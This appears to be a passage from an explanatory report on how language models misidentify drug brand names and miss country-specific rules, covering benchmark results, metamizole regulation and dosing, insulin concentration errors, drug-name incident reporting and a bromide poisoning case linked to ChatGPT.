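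In the second test, the models had to determine whether a list of ingredients matched a product. Half of the 220 lists were correct, and in the other half the researchers replaced 50% of the ingredients. The table shows some of the results, with the numbers of lists calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct lists accepted (of 110) | Wrong lists accepted (of 110) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
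| Llama 3 Chinese 8B | 110 | 110 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 76 | 55% |
| HuatuoGPT2 7B | 18 | 4 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 46 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 Chinese 8B with retrieval | 110 | 39 | 82% |

Llama 3 scored 50% by answering "Yes" to every question. The researchers added retrieval, which put the ten most relevant pharmacopoeia entries before each question, and accuracy rose to 82%. The model still accepted 39 of the 110 wrong lists (35%). The paper doesn't separate cases where the search missed the right entry from cases where the model was given the entry and still answered wrongly.

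The test was also unusually favourable to retrieval, because every product in it came from the book that the system searched. A chatbot's source may not include a user's medicine. However, the models were small or already old in 2025, and a current model might make much better use of the same entries.

### Brands that are common in one country and rare in training text

A brand that millions of people in one country recognise may hardly appear in a model's training data, and there are many such brands. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026), a study of prescriptions in rural Bangladesh, compiled a dictionary of 27,880 brands for 1,682 ingredients, about four times as many brands as the RABBITS researchers found in RxNorm.

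The studies above suggest that a model asked about one of these brands may treat the name much like an invented one. It could then describe the effects of a drug with a similar name, or of one that fits the illness in the question, without any sign of doubt. This is an inference, because no published study appears to have compared answers about brands that are common in their own country but differ in how often they occur in training text.

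The closest measurements come from *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5 photographs of 200 prescriptions from Indian clinics. The models had to transcribe each prescription and add the active ingredient of every medicine. Doctors had usually written only the brand name, so the models had to supply the ingredient from memory.

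Each model processed every prescription three times, for 600 runs per model. The number of invented drugs and wrong ingredients ranged from 446 for Muse Spark 1.2 to 600 for GPT-5.6, or roughly 0.7 to 1 per run. The models gave wrong ingredients for real medicines more often than they listed drugs that were not on the page. The scoring accepted alternative names for the same ingredient, so a model that wrote "acetaminophen" for paracetamol would not have lost marks.

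Somil and colleagues attribute most of these errors to gaps in knowledge about drugs. Some may have come from misread handwriting, since a model that misreads a brand name can give the right ingredient for the wrong brand. The study did not measure how rare each brand was or compare the results with American prescriptions. It does show that recent leading models still make this kind of error on real prescriptions.

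A preference for famous brands could add to the problem. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models favoured familiar brands over others with the same active ingredient. But the study looked at which products the models recommended, and a model that recommends famous brands might still identify an obscure one correctly.

Guessing a drug from its brand name sometimes works, because companies often build brand names from the ingredient's name. Letrax, for example, is the Iranian brand of letrozole. In Thailand, two drugs are registered under the brand name Gemzil, and the obvious guess, gemfibrozil, is right for only one of them.

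## The same drug under different national rules

A language model can identify a medicine correctly and still give advice that is wrong for the user's country. Each country decides whether companies may sell a drug, whether buyers need a prescription, which strengths pharmacies stock and what dose to recommend.

### Metamizole: one painkiller, many rules

Metamizole, or dipyrone, is a painkiller that European companies have sold since 1922 under more than 40 brand names. In rare cases it causes agranulocytosis, a sharp fall in the white blood cells that fight infection, which can be fatal. EMA's *Assessment report* (2024) lists 18 European countries that allow the drug and several that do not. Pink Sheet's *Old Painkiller, Old Concern*, a trade press article, adds that the United States and Britain ban it.

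| Country | Rule for metamizole in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland | On sale without a prescription |
| Germany, Italy, Spain and 11 others | Prescription only |
| Netherlands | Prescription only, from a pain specialist |
| Finland | No product left after the company withdrew the last one |
| Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden | Not authorised |
| Britain, United States | Banned |

The rules also change over time. Sweden withdrew metamizole in 1975, later reinstated it, and withdrew it for good in 1999, according to Prescrire International's *Sagas* (2025). A model's training data could therefore include contradictory statements about the same country that were each correct when written.

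In Finland, the regulator received 20 reports of agranulocytosis or a similar fall in white blood cells between 2011 and 2015, two of them fatal. It added warnings and ended the sale of large packs in 2017, but 12 more reports followed. After stronger warnings in 2021, it received seven more, one of them fatal, and the company decided that the risk outweighed the benefit. The EMA's safety committee then reviewed the evidence for the whole European Union and concluded that, for metamizole in general, the benefit outweighed the risk.

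Estimates of the risk vary widely, even within Germany. One German study found 7.9 cases per million prescriptions, while another found one per 1,602, or about 624 per million. A Swedish study found one per 1,439, or about 695 per million. The lower German figure was based on reported cases, so it probably missed many. The EMA committee could not determine whether the differences came from the studies' methods, how patients used the drug, or real differences in susceptibility.

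EMA's *Measures to minimise serious outcomes of known side effect with painkiller metamizole* (2024) advises patients to stop taking the drug and get medical help immediately if they develop fever, chills, a sore throat or painful sores in the mouth. These symptoms can appear at any time during treatment or shortly afterwards, even in people who have taken metamizole before without trouble. The EMA no longer recommends routine blood counts, because it found no evidence that they detect the side effect early. Finland had previously told doctors to check the blood every week if treatment lasted longer than a week, so a model that repeats that advice would be out of date. The Spanish regulator's *Metamizol y riesgo de agranulocitosis* (AEMPS, 2024) also stresses recognising symptoms early.

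### Codeine, paracetamol and insulin

Prescription rules also differ for codeine, an opioid painkiller. British pharmacies have long sold low-dose tablets that combine codeine and paracetamol without a prescription. France has required a prescription for all codeine products since July 2017, and Australia since February 2018. An Australian who asks a chatbot what to buy for a bad toothache could get accurate information about codeine but be unable to buy it without a prescription. Some countries also require travellers to get permission before bringing codeine in.

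A regular-strength paracetamol tablet contains 325 mg in the United States, while a standard British tablet contains 500 mg. The limit printed on American packs of the 325 mg tablets is commonly ten in 24 hours, or 3,250 mg. Ten British tablets contain 5,000 mg, which is above the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg a day. An answer that gives the limit only as a number of tablets is therefore unsafe when the model does not know the user's country.

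Differences in insulin strength can cause a larger error. Most countries use insulin with 100 units per millilitre (U-100), but pharmacies in India also sell vials with 40 units per millilitre (U-40). Syringes are marked in units, and the markings are correct for only one concentration. If a person who needs 20 units fills a U-40 syringe to the 20-unit mark with U-100 insulin, the dose will be 50 units.

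| Syringe | Volume at the 20-unit mark | Insulin in the vial | Actual dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-40 | 20 / 40 = 0.5 ml | U-40 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 units |
| U-40 | 20 / 40 = 0.5 ml | U-100 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 units |
| U-100 | 20 / 100 = 0.2 ml | U-40 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 units |

In the second row, the person injects two and a half times the intended dose, which could lower their blood sugar dangerously. A chatbot that confirms "20 units" would be right about the dose but would not prevent the overdose. To do that, it would have to ask what is printed on the vial and the syringe.

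### Two national doses for metamizole

Recommended doses can differ even between countries that both allow a drug. German leaflets for 500 mg metamizole tablets generally allow a larger single dose than the Spanish AEMPS label for Nolotil, a brand of metamizole.

| For most adults | Spain (Nolotil capsules) | Germany (500 mg tablets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest single dose | 575 mg (1 capsule) | 1,000 mg (2 tablets) |
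| Doses per day | Up to 6 | Up to 4 |
| Daily maximum | 3,450 mg | 4,000 mg |

Capsule size probably explains much of the difference, since two Spanish capsules contain 1,150 mg, which is more than the German limit for a single dose. Neither country's advice is wrong, but a model that applied the German number of pills to the Spanish product would recommend too high a dose.

Research articles can contain much higher doses. *Metamizole* (2026), a review in a German medical journal, cites evidence that 2,000 mg three times a day relieved cancer pain as well as 60 mg of oral morphine. That is 6,000 mg a day, well above both maximums in the table. A model that took its dose from this kind of study would give the wrong advice to someone with a headache, even though the drug was right and the source was real.

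### Four places in one traveller's question

Asking a person which country they are in may not be enough to establish which rules apply. It can also matter where they bought the medicine, where a doctor prescribed it, and where people speak their language.

In an invented example, an Englishwoman lives in Germany, where her doctor prescribes metamizole after an operation and tells her to take two tablets up to four times a day. She fills the prescription while visiting Spain, and the pharmacist gives her Nolotil. A week later, in Stockholm, she asks a chatbot in English, "I have a fever and a sore throat. Can I take more Nolotil, and where can I buy it here?"

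| Place | In this case | What it tells the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where she bought the medicine | Spain | Nolotil is metamizole, and each capsule contains 575 mg |
| Where her doctor prescribed it | Germany | The instructions assume 500 mg tablets |
| Where she is now | Sweden | Pharmacies do not stock metamizole, and she needs a Swedish clinic |
| Where people speak her language | Britain, the United States and many other countries | She reads English |

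If she follows the German instructions with the Spanish capsules, she could take eight a day, or 8 × 575 = 4,600 mg, which exceeds both countries' maximums. To detect this, the chatbot needs information on both where she bought the drug and where her doctor prescribed it.

But the most important advice is the same in all four places. Fever and a sore throat are warning signs of agranulocytosis, so she should stop taking Nolotil and get a blood test immediately. She should also tell the clinic that the drug is metamizole, because Swedish doctors may not recognise the Spanish brand name.

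A chatbot that considered only one place could miss this. If it assumed Spain, it might explain how to get more Nolotil from a pharmacy. If it assumed Britain because she wrote in English, it might say that the drug is banned and offer an alternative for the fever. The alternative might make her feel better while the infection got worse.

Her nationality should not change the warning either. British and Spanish media have reported on British people who came to harm after getting metamizole in Spain, and some people have suggested that the British are more susceptible. The EMA committee found only anecdotal evidence for this.

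### Which country models assume

*Location Not Found*, the April 2026 study of place-dependent questions, measured which country's answer models give when nobody names a country. The researchers asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, on topics such as the legal drinking age, the emergency phone number and the retirement age. The answer key covered 49 countries and regions. None of the questions was about medicine.

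The American answer is sometimes also correct elsewhere, so counting American answers would exaggerate the bias. Spanish speakers in Mexico and the United States both call 911 in an emergency, for example, while those in Spain call 112. The researchers therefore subtracted the matches they would expect by coincidence:

US bias = share of replies that include the American answer − average share of the language's countries where that answer is correct

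Across the 11 languages other than English, models included the American answer in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%. The bias therefore averaged 24 percentage points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

The researchers sorted these replies into types. The table leaves out coincidental matches. The metamizole examples are illustrations and were not in the test.

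| Type | Share of replies | What the same error could look like for metamizole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | A German speaker learns that the drug needs a prescription, and also that it is banned |
| Prefers the local answer that matches the American one | 8.7% | A French speaker in Belgium learns that the drug is unavailable, which is true in France |
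| Replaces the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | An Italian speaker learns that the drug is banned |
| Only uses the United States as a comparison | 1.4% | An answer about Spain explains how American rules differ |

Models also favoured some countries over others with the same language. In English, they gave the American answer too often and the Australian, New Zealand and South African answers too rarely. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over countries such as Bolivia and Honduras. They tended to favour countries with larger populations, but having about ten times as many speakers gave a country only a modest advantage.

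Training models to follow instructions increased their American bias but also made them treat countries that share a language more evenly. The trained models listed more possible answers, and the extra answers often included the American one. Models whose lists grew more tended to show larger increases in bias (correlation 0.95). A chatbot that covers several countries to be safe may therefore still give American rules too often.

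When the researchers named the country, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes were American answers.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to medicines. The bias was 30 points for questions about the state and the country but only 5 for questions about law, and drug rules are a kind of law. However, the test included only three law questions, and the American answer matched the local one by coincidence more than half the time. The newest models tested included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

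### Advice that follows a country's guidelines

The nearest comparison in medicine is a test of advice on bowel cancer screening. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) invented 54 patient cases and sent them to ChatGPT-4.5 from Canada, Italy, Romania and Britain on the same day in April 2025. They compared the answers with each country's guidelines, or with the judgement of local surgeons where the guidelines had gaps.

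| Country | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 27 (50.0%) | 23 | 4 |
| Italy | 34 (63.0%) | 15 | 5 |
| Romania | 22 (40.7%) | 32 | 0 |
| Britain | 30 (55.6%) | 17 | 7 |

In one case, ChatGPT recommended yearly checks for a 65-year-old who had had a polyp (a growth in the bowel) removed, although the guidelines called for a check after three years. It also sometimes gave advice that did not match the confident heading above it.

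The language of the question made almost no difference. In Italy, questions in Italian produced 35 fully correct answers and the same questions in English produced 34. In Romania, Romanian and English both produced 22. The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Romania had the fewest fully correct answers but also no incorrect ones. The surgeons there had to fill gaps in the national guidelines, so the marking may have differed as much as the advice. The same answer could also be correct under one country's guidelines and wrong under another's.

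*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers many more guidelines. The researchers extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 documents from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. For each recommendation, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor applied it. The researchers cut the conversation just before the doctor applied the recommendation and had eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, write the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply contained the recommendation.

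GPT-5 included it in 63.2% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 50.0% and Llama 3 8B in 21.8%. Every model did slightly worse on 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm. The eight models date from April 2024 to August 2025, so current ones may do better.

When shown the complete conversation, the models found the recommendation in 71.1% to 89.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. That may be partly right, but a model can find a recommendation in a text without already knowing it. Naming the source guideline requires more knowledge, and the models did so in only 3.6% to 29.7% of cases. GPT-5 was usually best at this, but Chinese models did better on guidelines from mainland China.

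The scoring could be too strict or too lenient. A sensible reply that first asked the patient a follow-up question could fail because it did not yet contain the recommendation. In another case, the guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for a cancer of the eye, and GPT-4o passed by mentioning immunotherapy in general. That answer would not tell a patient which drug to ask about.

The benchmark also cannot measure how often models follow the wrong country's guidelines. The program that wrote the conversations received the guideline's country and instructions to fit the conversation to it. But the scores do not distinguish errors caused by missing information about the local recommendation from errors caused by following another country's. Supplying the local guidelines, as clinics in Kenya have done for one model, could help with both problems, but only if someone first identifies the right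 country.

### Should medical answers agree across languages?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, a September 2026 review by Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, calls the two positions consistency and adaptation.

Supporters of consistency argue that medical knowledge is the same in any language, so a different answer in Hindi than in English is probably an error. Many test collections are built on this assumption. Two of them are translations of a Spanish medical licensing exam that keep the Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones, and doctors elsewhere were not consulted.

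Supporters of adaptation reply that medical practice varies and that such tests can give good local advice low scores. One study in the review examined a chatbot that gave health information to women in India. A widely used scoring system marked down its dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in American shops. The system also rejected advice on breastfeeding for omitting American federal law.

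Metamizole shows where each position works and where it fails.

| Question | Same answer in every language | Answer adapted to the language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can metamizole cause agranulocytosis? | Works, because the answer is yes everywhere | Could weaken the warning in languages of countries where the drug is common |
| Can I buy it without a prescription? | Fails, because the answer is yes in Poland and no in Germany | Fails for a Polish speaker in Germany |

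Consistency is clearly better for the first question. For the second, both positions fail because they tie the answer to language, but the rule depends on the place. Bui and colleagues themselves warn that language is a poor guide to culture, and their review found no test that separates facts that should stay the same from advice that may vary.

For osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, the American guideline combines a bone scan with a risk calculator that uses about ten facts about the patient. The calculator used in German-speaking countries takes about 50 more. Both are meant to identify patients likely to break a bone, but they could give different results for the same woman. An answer about whether she needs a drug should therefore identify the guideline it is based on.

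Bui and colleagues also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the positions. Among language technology researchers, 61% supported consistency, compared with 54% of medical professionals and 19% of anthropologists. Support among medical professionals was 65% in Germany and 43% in the United States.

Survey respondents had to choose between an answer that ignores language and one that follows the medical practices of the language's culture. Neither option describes a drug answer that depends on the user's country but not on their language. Some respondents commented that language and culture are different, and others wanted the model to keep the medical content the same but adapt how it explains it. The review found no study of whether patients do better with consistent or adapted answers.

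Whatever the outcome of the wider debate, a model's answer about the availability of metamizole should depend on where the user is. A Polish speaker and a Swedish speaker in Stockholm should both learn that Swedish pharmacies do not sell it. If the Polish speaker asks the same question in Warsaw, the answer should change.

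## What incident reports show about name errors

Most known cases of harm from confused drug names come from voluntary reports. These reports often explain how a mix-up happened, but they are a poor guide to how often mix-ups happen. They also contain very little about advice from chatbots.

### How voluntary reporting works

In the United States, a pharmacist who notices a mix-up between two drug names can report it to ISMP or to MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, which also takes reports from patients. The FDA keeps reports in a database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, where its staff can search for other cases involving the same two names.

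England's main national system for recording patient safety incidents, Learn from Patient Safety Events, collects about 3 million records a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. Most records come from hospitals, where staff enter an incident into local software that forwards it automatically. Recording is largely voluntary, but providers must report the most serious incidents to a second national system, which NHS England plans to close. Patients can use a separate online form, as NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* explains.

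A report usually combines a written account with fixed categories. The English system grades physical and psychological harm separately. An American form for medication events, which the health data standards body HL7 publishes in electronic form, has fields for the drug's generic name and its ingredient's RxNorm code. Another field records the stage at which the error began, regardless of when someone discovered it.

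The written account in an incident report is important for identifying name errors. If a report of the Dilacor poisoning gave only the generic names, diltiazem and digoxin, a reader could not tell that the two products shared a brand name.

### The American count of 26,604 errors

The most widely quoted figures come from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), an organisation that sets quality standards for medicines. In 2008 it published an analysis of 26,604 records of look-alike, sound-alike errors from 2003 to 2006. According to Relias Media's *Too many look-alike, sound-alike drug names*, 26,092 of these came from MEDMARX, a reporting programme with more than 670 participating health care facilities, and 512 came from a programme that USP ran with ISMP. More than 25,000 of the records described mix-ups that had occurred, and the rest described circumstances that could have led to one.

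USP used these records to compile a list of 3,170 pairs of confusing names. All the names were approved in the United States, so the list could not include pairs of an American brand and a foreign one.

USP also reported that 1.4% of something involved harm, and later accounts disagree about what.

| Source | What the 1.4% appears to be a share of | What that would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hospitalist | Recorded name errors | 384 errors led to harm or death |
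| Lizano-Díez and colleagues | Pairs of names | About 44 pairs led to harm |
| Drug Topics | All medical errors | Confusing names cause at least 1.4% of all medical errors |

The first reading is correct. The Hospitalist's *USP Asks Physicians' Help in Heading Off Medication Errors* gives the number behind the percentage, and 384 / 26,604 = 1.4%. Lizano-Díez, Figueiredo-Escribá and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors*, put the percentage directly after the 3,170 pairs, so it seems to refer to them. Drug Topics' *USP study finds drug-name confusion causes drug errors* cannot be right, because the analysis included only name errors and so can't show what share of all errors involve names.

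The correct figure is 384 errors, but sources differ on whether all of them caused harm. The Hospitalist writes that they resulted in harm or death, while Relias Media writes only that patients might have been harmed.

Seven of the errors caused a death or may have contributed to one. Two of these deaths involved mix-ups between Reminyl (galantamine, for Alzheimer's disease) and Amaryl (glimepiride, for diabetes). Amaryl can lower blood sugar to a fatal level. The manufacturer changed Reminyl's name to Razadyne in 2005. In another case, a doctor about to insert a breathing tube ordered rocuronium, which relaxes the muscles, and the nurse gave vecuronium, a similar drug. The patient died of an abnormal heart rhythm.

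Some errors took more than one step. In one, a person heard an order for Ferro-Sequel, an iron supplement, and wrote down "Serrosequel". Someone else then read this as Seroquel, an antipsychotic.

### Brintellix and Brilinta

Brilinta (ticagrelor), which helps prevent blood clots, entered the US market in 2011. In September 2013 the FDA approved the antidepressant Brintellix (vortioxetine). By June 2015 the agency had 50 reports of confusion between the two drugs, and it issued a public alert that July.

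In 12 of the 50 cases, a patient received the wrong drug, though there were no reports that anyone took it. Six of these errors began with the prescription and six with the dispensing, according to Mezher (2015), in *FDA: Brand Name Confusion Led to Dozens of Medication Errors*. The other 38 were potential errors that somebody caught in time. One pharmacist mistook Brintellix for a blood thinner and refused to dispense it because the patient could not safely take blood thinners.

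The names look and sound alike, but the way people entered them into computers also contributed to the errors. ISMP's president, Michael Cohen, told Pharmacy Times that doctors and pharmacists often typed "B-R-I" and selected the first drug that appeared.

By May 2016 the FDA (2016) had found five more cases, two of them serious. In one, a patient taking Brilinta had a lung biopsy. Staff had mistaken Brilinta for Brintellix in the patient's medication record, so they took no precautions against bleeding. The patient had bleeding and a partly collapsed lung after the biopsy. In the other case, an older patient received Brintellix instead of Brilinta, took it for nine days, fell, and was hospitalized. The fall may have been due to dizziness, a known side effect of Brintellix.

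The biopsy patient, like the patient in the Cartia case, had been taking the right drug, so a count of wrongly dispensed medicines would leave the biopsy case out. It was the most serious of the 55.

The FDA and the manufacturer, Takeda, agreed to change the name to Trintellix, and the renamed product was due in pharmacies from June 2016. The European Union kept the original name. Lizano-Díez and colleagues argue that either the errors did not happen in Europe or, much more likely, nobody reported them. They blame a culture in which people treat an error as a sign of poor professional performance.

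A simpler explanation is that ticagrelor has a different brand name, Brilique, in the European Union. The table uses the letter-pair measure described earlier for Ambien and Amyben.

| Names on sale together | Similarity by letter pairs | Both start with "Bri"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brintellix and Brilinta (United States, until 2016) | 0.63 | Yes |
| Trintellix and Brilinta (United States, after the change) | 0.50 | No |
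| Brintellix and Brilique (European Union) | 0.38 | Yes |

By this measure, the European names were less alike than the American ones, even after the American name change. Someone who typed only three letters could still have picked the wrong name, so some European errors may well have gone unreported. But the difference in names could also explain the lack of reports, which is therefore weak evidence of a culture of not reporting errors.

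The American change also left vortioxetine with two brand names, Trintellix in the United States and Brintellix in the European Union, so an American traveller may not recognise the drug in a European pharmacy.

### Severe skin reactions in France

In *"Look-alike" and "sound-alike" medicines*, Cassius, Davis and colleagues (2018) report eight cases of skin reactions that followed a mix-up between drugs. They searched the French authorities' records from 1985 to 2016 and collected cases from a network of dermatologists.

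| Intended drug | Drug received | Severe reactions | Milder reactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamisil (terbinafine, for fungal infections) | Lamictal (lamotrigine, for epilepsy) | 4 | 2 |
| Meteoxane (a digestive medicine) | Methotrexate (for cancer and immune diseases) | 0 | 1 |
| Daktarin (an antifungal) | Dakin (an antiseptic) | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four severe cases were Stevens-Johnson syndrome or toxic epidermal necrolysis, two forms of a disease in which the skin blisters and peels away. The fourth was DRESS, a drug reaction that can also damage internal organs. Lamotrigine is known to cause such reactions, so doctors normally start it at a low dose and raise it slowly. A patient who receives it by mistake may not get that gradual increase.

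The researchers also compared the names of drugs that carry a high risk of these reactions with other names on the French market, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 for similarity in spelling. Lamisil and Lamictal, at 0.75, were one of 35 pairs that scored above 0.7. Arthrocine and Erythrocine scored higher, at 0.82, but did not appear among the eight cases. A high score therefore marks a pair worth checking, but the danger also depends on the drugs themselves.

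Half of the cases were severe, but that share can't be applied to all such mix-ups, because the researchers looked only for patients who had a reaction. The database search also relied on codes for a drug error or an overdose. If a doctor treated the rash without discovering the mix-up, the case would probably be recorded as an ordinary side effect of lamotrigine, and the search would miss it.

### Why a count is not a rate

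A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of prescriptions for the two drugs. Reports provide only the numerator, and only part of it. The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = opportunities for error × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

The USP figures show how much the first term matters. Pharmacy technicians made the initial error in 38.5% of the records and pharmacists in 23.7%. Nearly every drug passes through a pharmacy, so these percentages don't mean that pharmacy staff are unusually careless. The antibiotic cefazolin was confused with 15 other drugs, the most of any drug. USP's vice president, Diane Cousins, suggested this was because antibiotics are used so often. She also said the total was "probably understated at best", because reporting was voluntary.

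The Brintellix reports are just as hard to interpret. The FDA received 50 reports in the 21 months before its alert and found five more over roughly the next nine months. The alert may have prevented errors, or people may have stopped reporting a problem the FDA already knew about. The number of prescriptions probably changed too.

Newer national data have the same limits. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) counts 804,069 incidents of all kinds recorded from January to March 2026. Of the 739,846 graded for physical harm, 94.2% involved low harm or none. Medications were among the things most often involved, but the publication does not count name errors separately, so it can't be used to update the old American figures.

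Recording varies between organisations, from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days among English acute hospital trusts. NHS England warns that a high figure may reflect a more open culture and a low one may reflect under-recording.

Most people get their everyday medicines from pharmacies and general practices, but only 12.2% of pharmacies and 9.2% of general practices recorded any incident in the quarter. Primary care as a whole accounted for 0.7% of the incidents. In *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, Naseralallah, Stewart and colleagues (2023) cite an English estimate that 40% of medication errors take place in outpatient and ambulatory care. The 0.7% and 40% figures cover different kinds of incident and define the setting differently, but a gap this large suggests that many errors outside hospital go unrecorded.

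Researchers can measure an error rate by checking a known number of prescriptions. The review by Naseralallah and colleagues found outpatient studies that reported errors in 23% to 92% of prescribed drugs. Many of these errors were in dosing, and the studies differed too much to combine. These figures don't give a rate for name errors.

### Why errors abroad seldom reach a report

An error in a foreign pharmacy is less likely to be noticed or reported. The pharmacist may never learn of it, because the customer has left the country. The customer may recover, blame the illness, or throw the box away. A doctor in the customer's home country who discovers the mix-up may not know where to report it.

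The reporting systems' rules also exclude some errors. NHS England collects information on care that the NHS provides or pays for, which doesn't include a mistake by a Spanish pharmacist serving an English tourist. The Dilacor poisoning may have become known only because the man was still taking the Serbian tablets after he got home.

The example below uses invented numbers to compare a confusing pair of names at home with a shared brand name abroad.

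| | Two similar names at home | One brand name shared with another country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptions filled per year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Errors | 100 | 100 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those reported | 20% | 2% |
| Expected reports per year | 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2 |

The shared name is 100 times as risky per prescription, but it leads to only one report every five years, while the similar names lead to ten a year. Ranking the two problems by number of reports would therefore put the less risky one first.

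For this reason, the near absence of recorded errors in the study by Merchant and colleagues does not establish that such errors are rare, although they could be. If researchers followed 300 travellers who filled prescriptions abroad and found no mix-ups, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below about 1%. (The usual rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of people followed.) Researchers cannot make this calculation from a reporting system with no reports, because they don't know how many travellers there were or how many errors went unnoticed.

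### A man poisoned by bromide after using ChatGPT

The best-documented case of poisoning linked to a chatbot's advice did not involve a drug name. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first did not report taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

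The man had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. The bromide in his blood reached 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

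ChatGPT's role is uncertain because the man's doctors had no record of the conversation. He told them he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought the answer had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. They guessed from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but answers vary with wording and earlier messages, so the test does not show what he saw.

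A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, referred Live Science to terms stating that the company's services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*).

The case resembles a name error in that a statement acceptable for one purpose became dangerous in another setting. But the man knew he was taking sodium bromide. No published case report appears to describe harm from a chatbot that confused two drug names.

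### What the systems record about chatbots

The lack of such a case is not very reassuring either, because much chatbot use for health information happens at home, where no staff are present to notice a mistake and record it. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) describes how British patients now paste their medication lists into commercial chatbots.

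ECRI, an American patient safety organisation that has owned ISMP since 2020, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among ten health technology hazards for 2026. The list draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and ECRI's own tests. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, the ranking reflects how urgent ECRI's experts consider each hazard, not necessarily how often it causes incidents or how severe those are. First place therefore doesn't show that chatbots cause more harm than the other nine hazards.

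ECRI tested general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, not products designed for health. In one test, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrosurgery electrode over the shoulder blade, which could burn the patient. None of the examples in ECRI's announcement involves a confused drug name.

Existing reporting systems have no obvious place to record bad advice from a chatbot. ECRI notes that general chatbots are not regulated as medical devices. NHS England's quarterly figures list "IT systems or software" as a common factor in incidents but do not report AI advice separately. Staff could describe the advice in the written account, but such descriptions would be hard to find among 3 million records a year without a category to search for.

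The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm linked to AI, includes the bromide case. Anyone can submit a report, but the database can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are because it relies on people submitting them.

### What a useful report would contain

The doctors in the bromide case did not have the conversation or know the exact version of the model. A report of a name error would need to include the conversation, the model version, and details of the medicine and the places involved.

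| Field | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Exact name on the pack, with strength, form and active ingredient | Identifies the drug the person had |
| Country where the person bought the drug, where a doctor prescribed it, and where the person asked the question | Shows which meaning and which rules applied |
| Model, version and date, and whether it searched the web | Lets others repeat the question while the version is still available |
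| The full question, with earlier messages and any photographs | Shows what information the model had |
| The full answer | Shows whether the model confused the drugs or the person misread it |
| What the person then took, and what happened | Separates a wrong answer from an error that reached the patient |

Suppose a woman in London asks a chatbot how often she can take Benadryl and gets the schedule for the American product. The report "Chatbot gave wrong dose for allergy tablets" would be accurate, but readers could learn little from it. If it also included "Benadryl One A Day, cetirizine 10 mg, bought in Britain" and the full conversation, they could see that the answer was for the wrong country's product. If she had typed only "Benadryl", they could also see that her message didn't identify the drug and that the right response was a clarifying question.

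A full conversation can contain names, diagnoses and other private details. NHS England already uses software, backed by staff, to remove identifying information from written accounts, and chat logs would need the same treatment. Patients would also have to save their conversations, since a doctor who treats them later usually has no other way to get the logs.

Better incident reports would still give only the number of reported errors. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many people asked about each medicine and in which country. Chatbot companies are the most likely to know how many people asked, but they may not know which country each person was in.

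## Testing a model for errors across countries

A test can measure an error rate, which incident reports cannot, because the testers know how many questions they asked. Researchers have tested language models on treatment and medication advice several times, but no published test appears to include questions about the same brand name in different countries.

### NOHARM and advice that could cause severe harm

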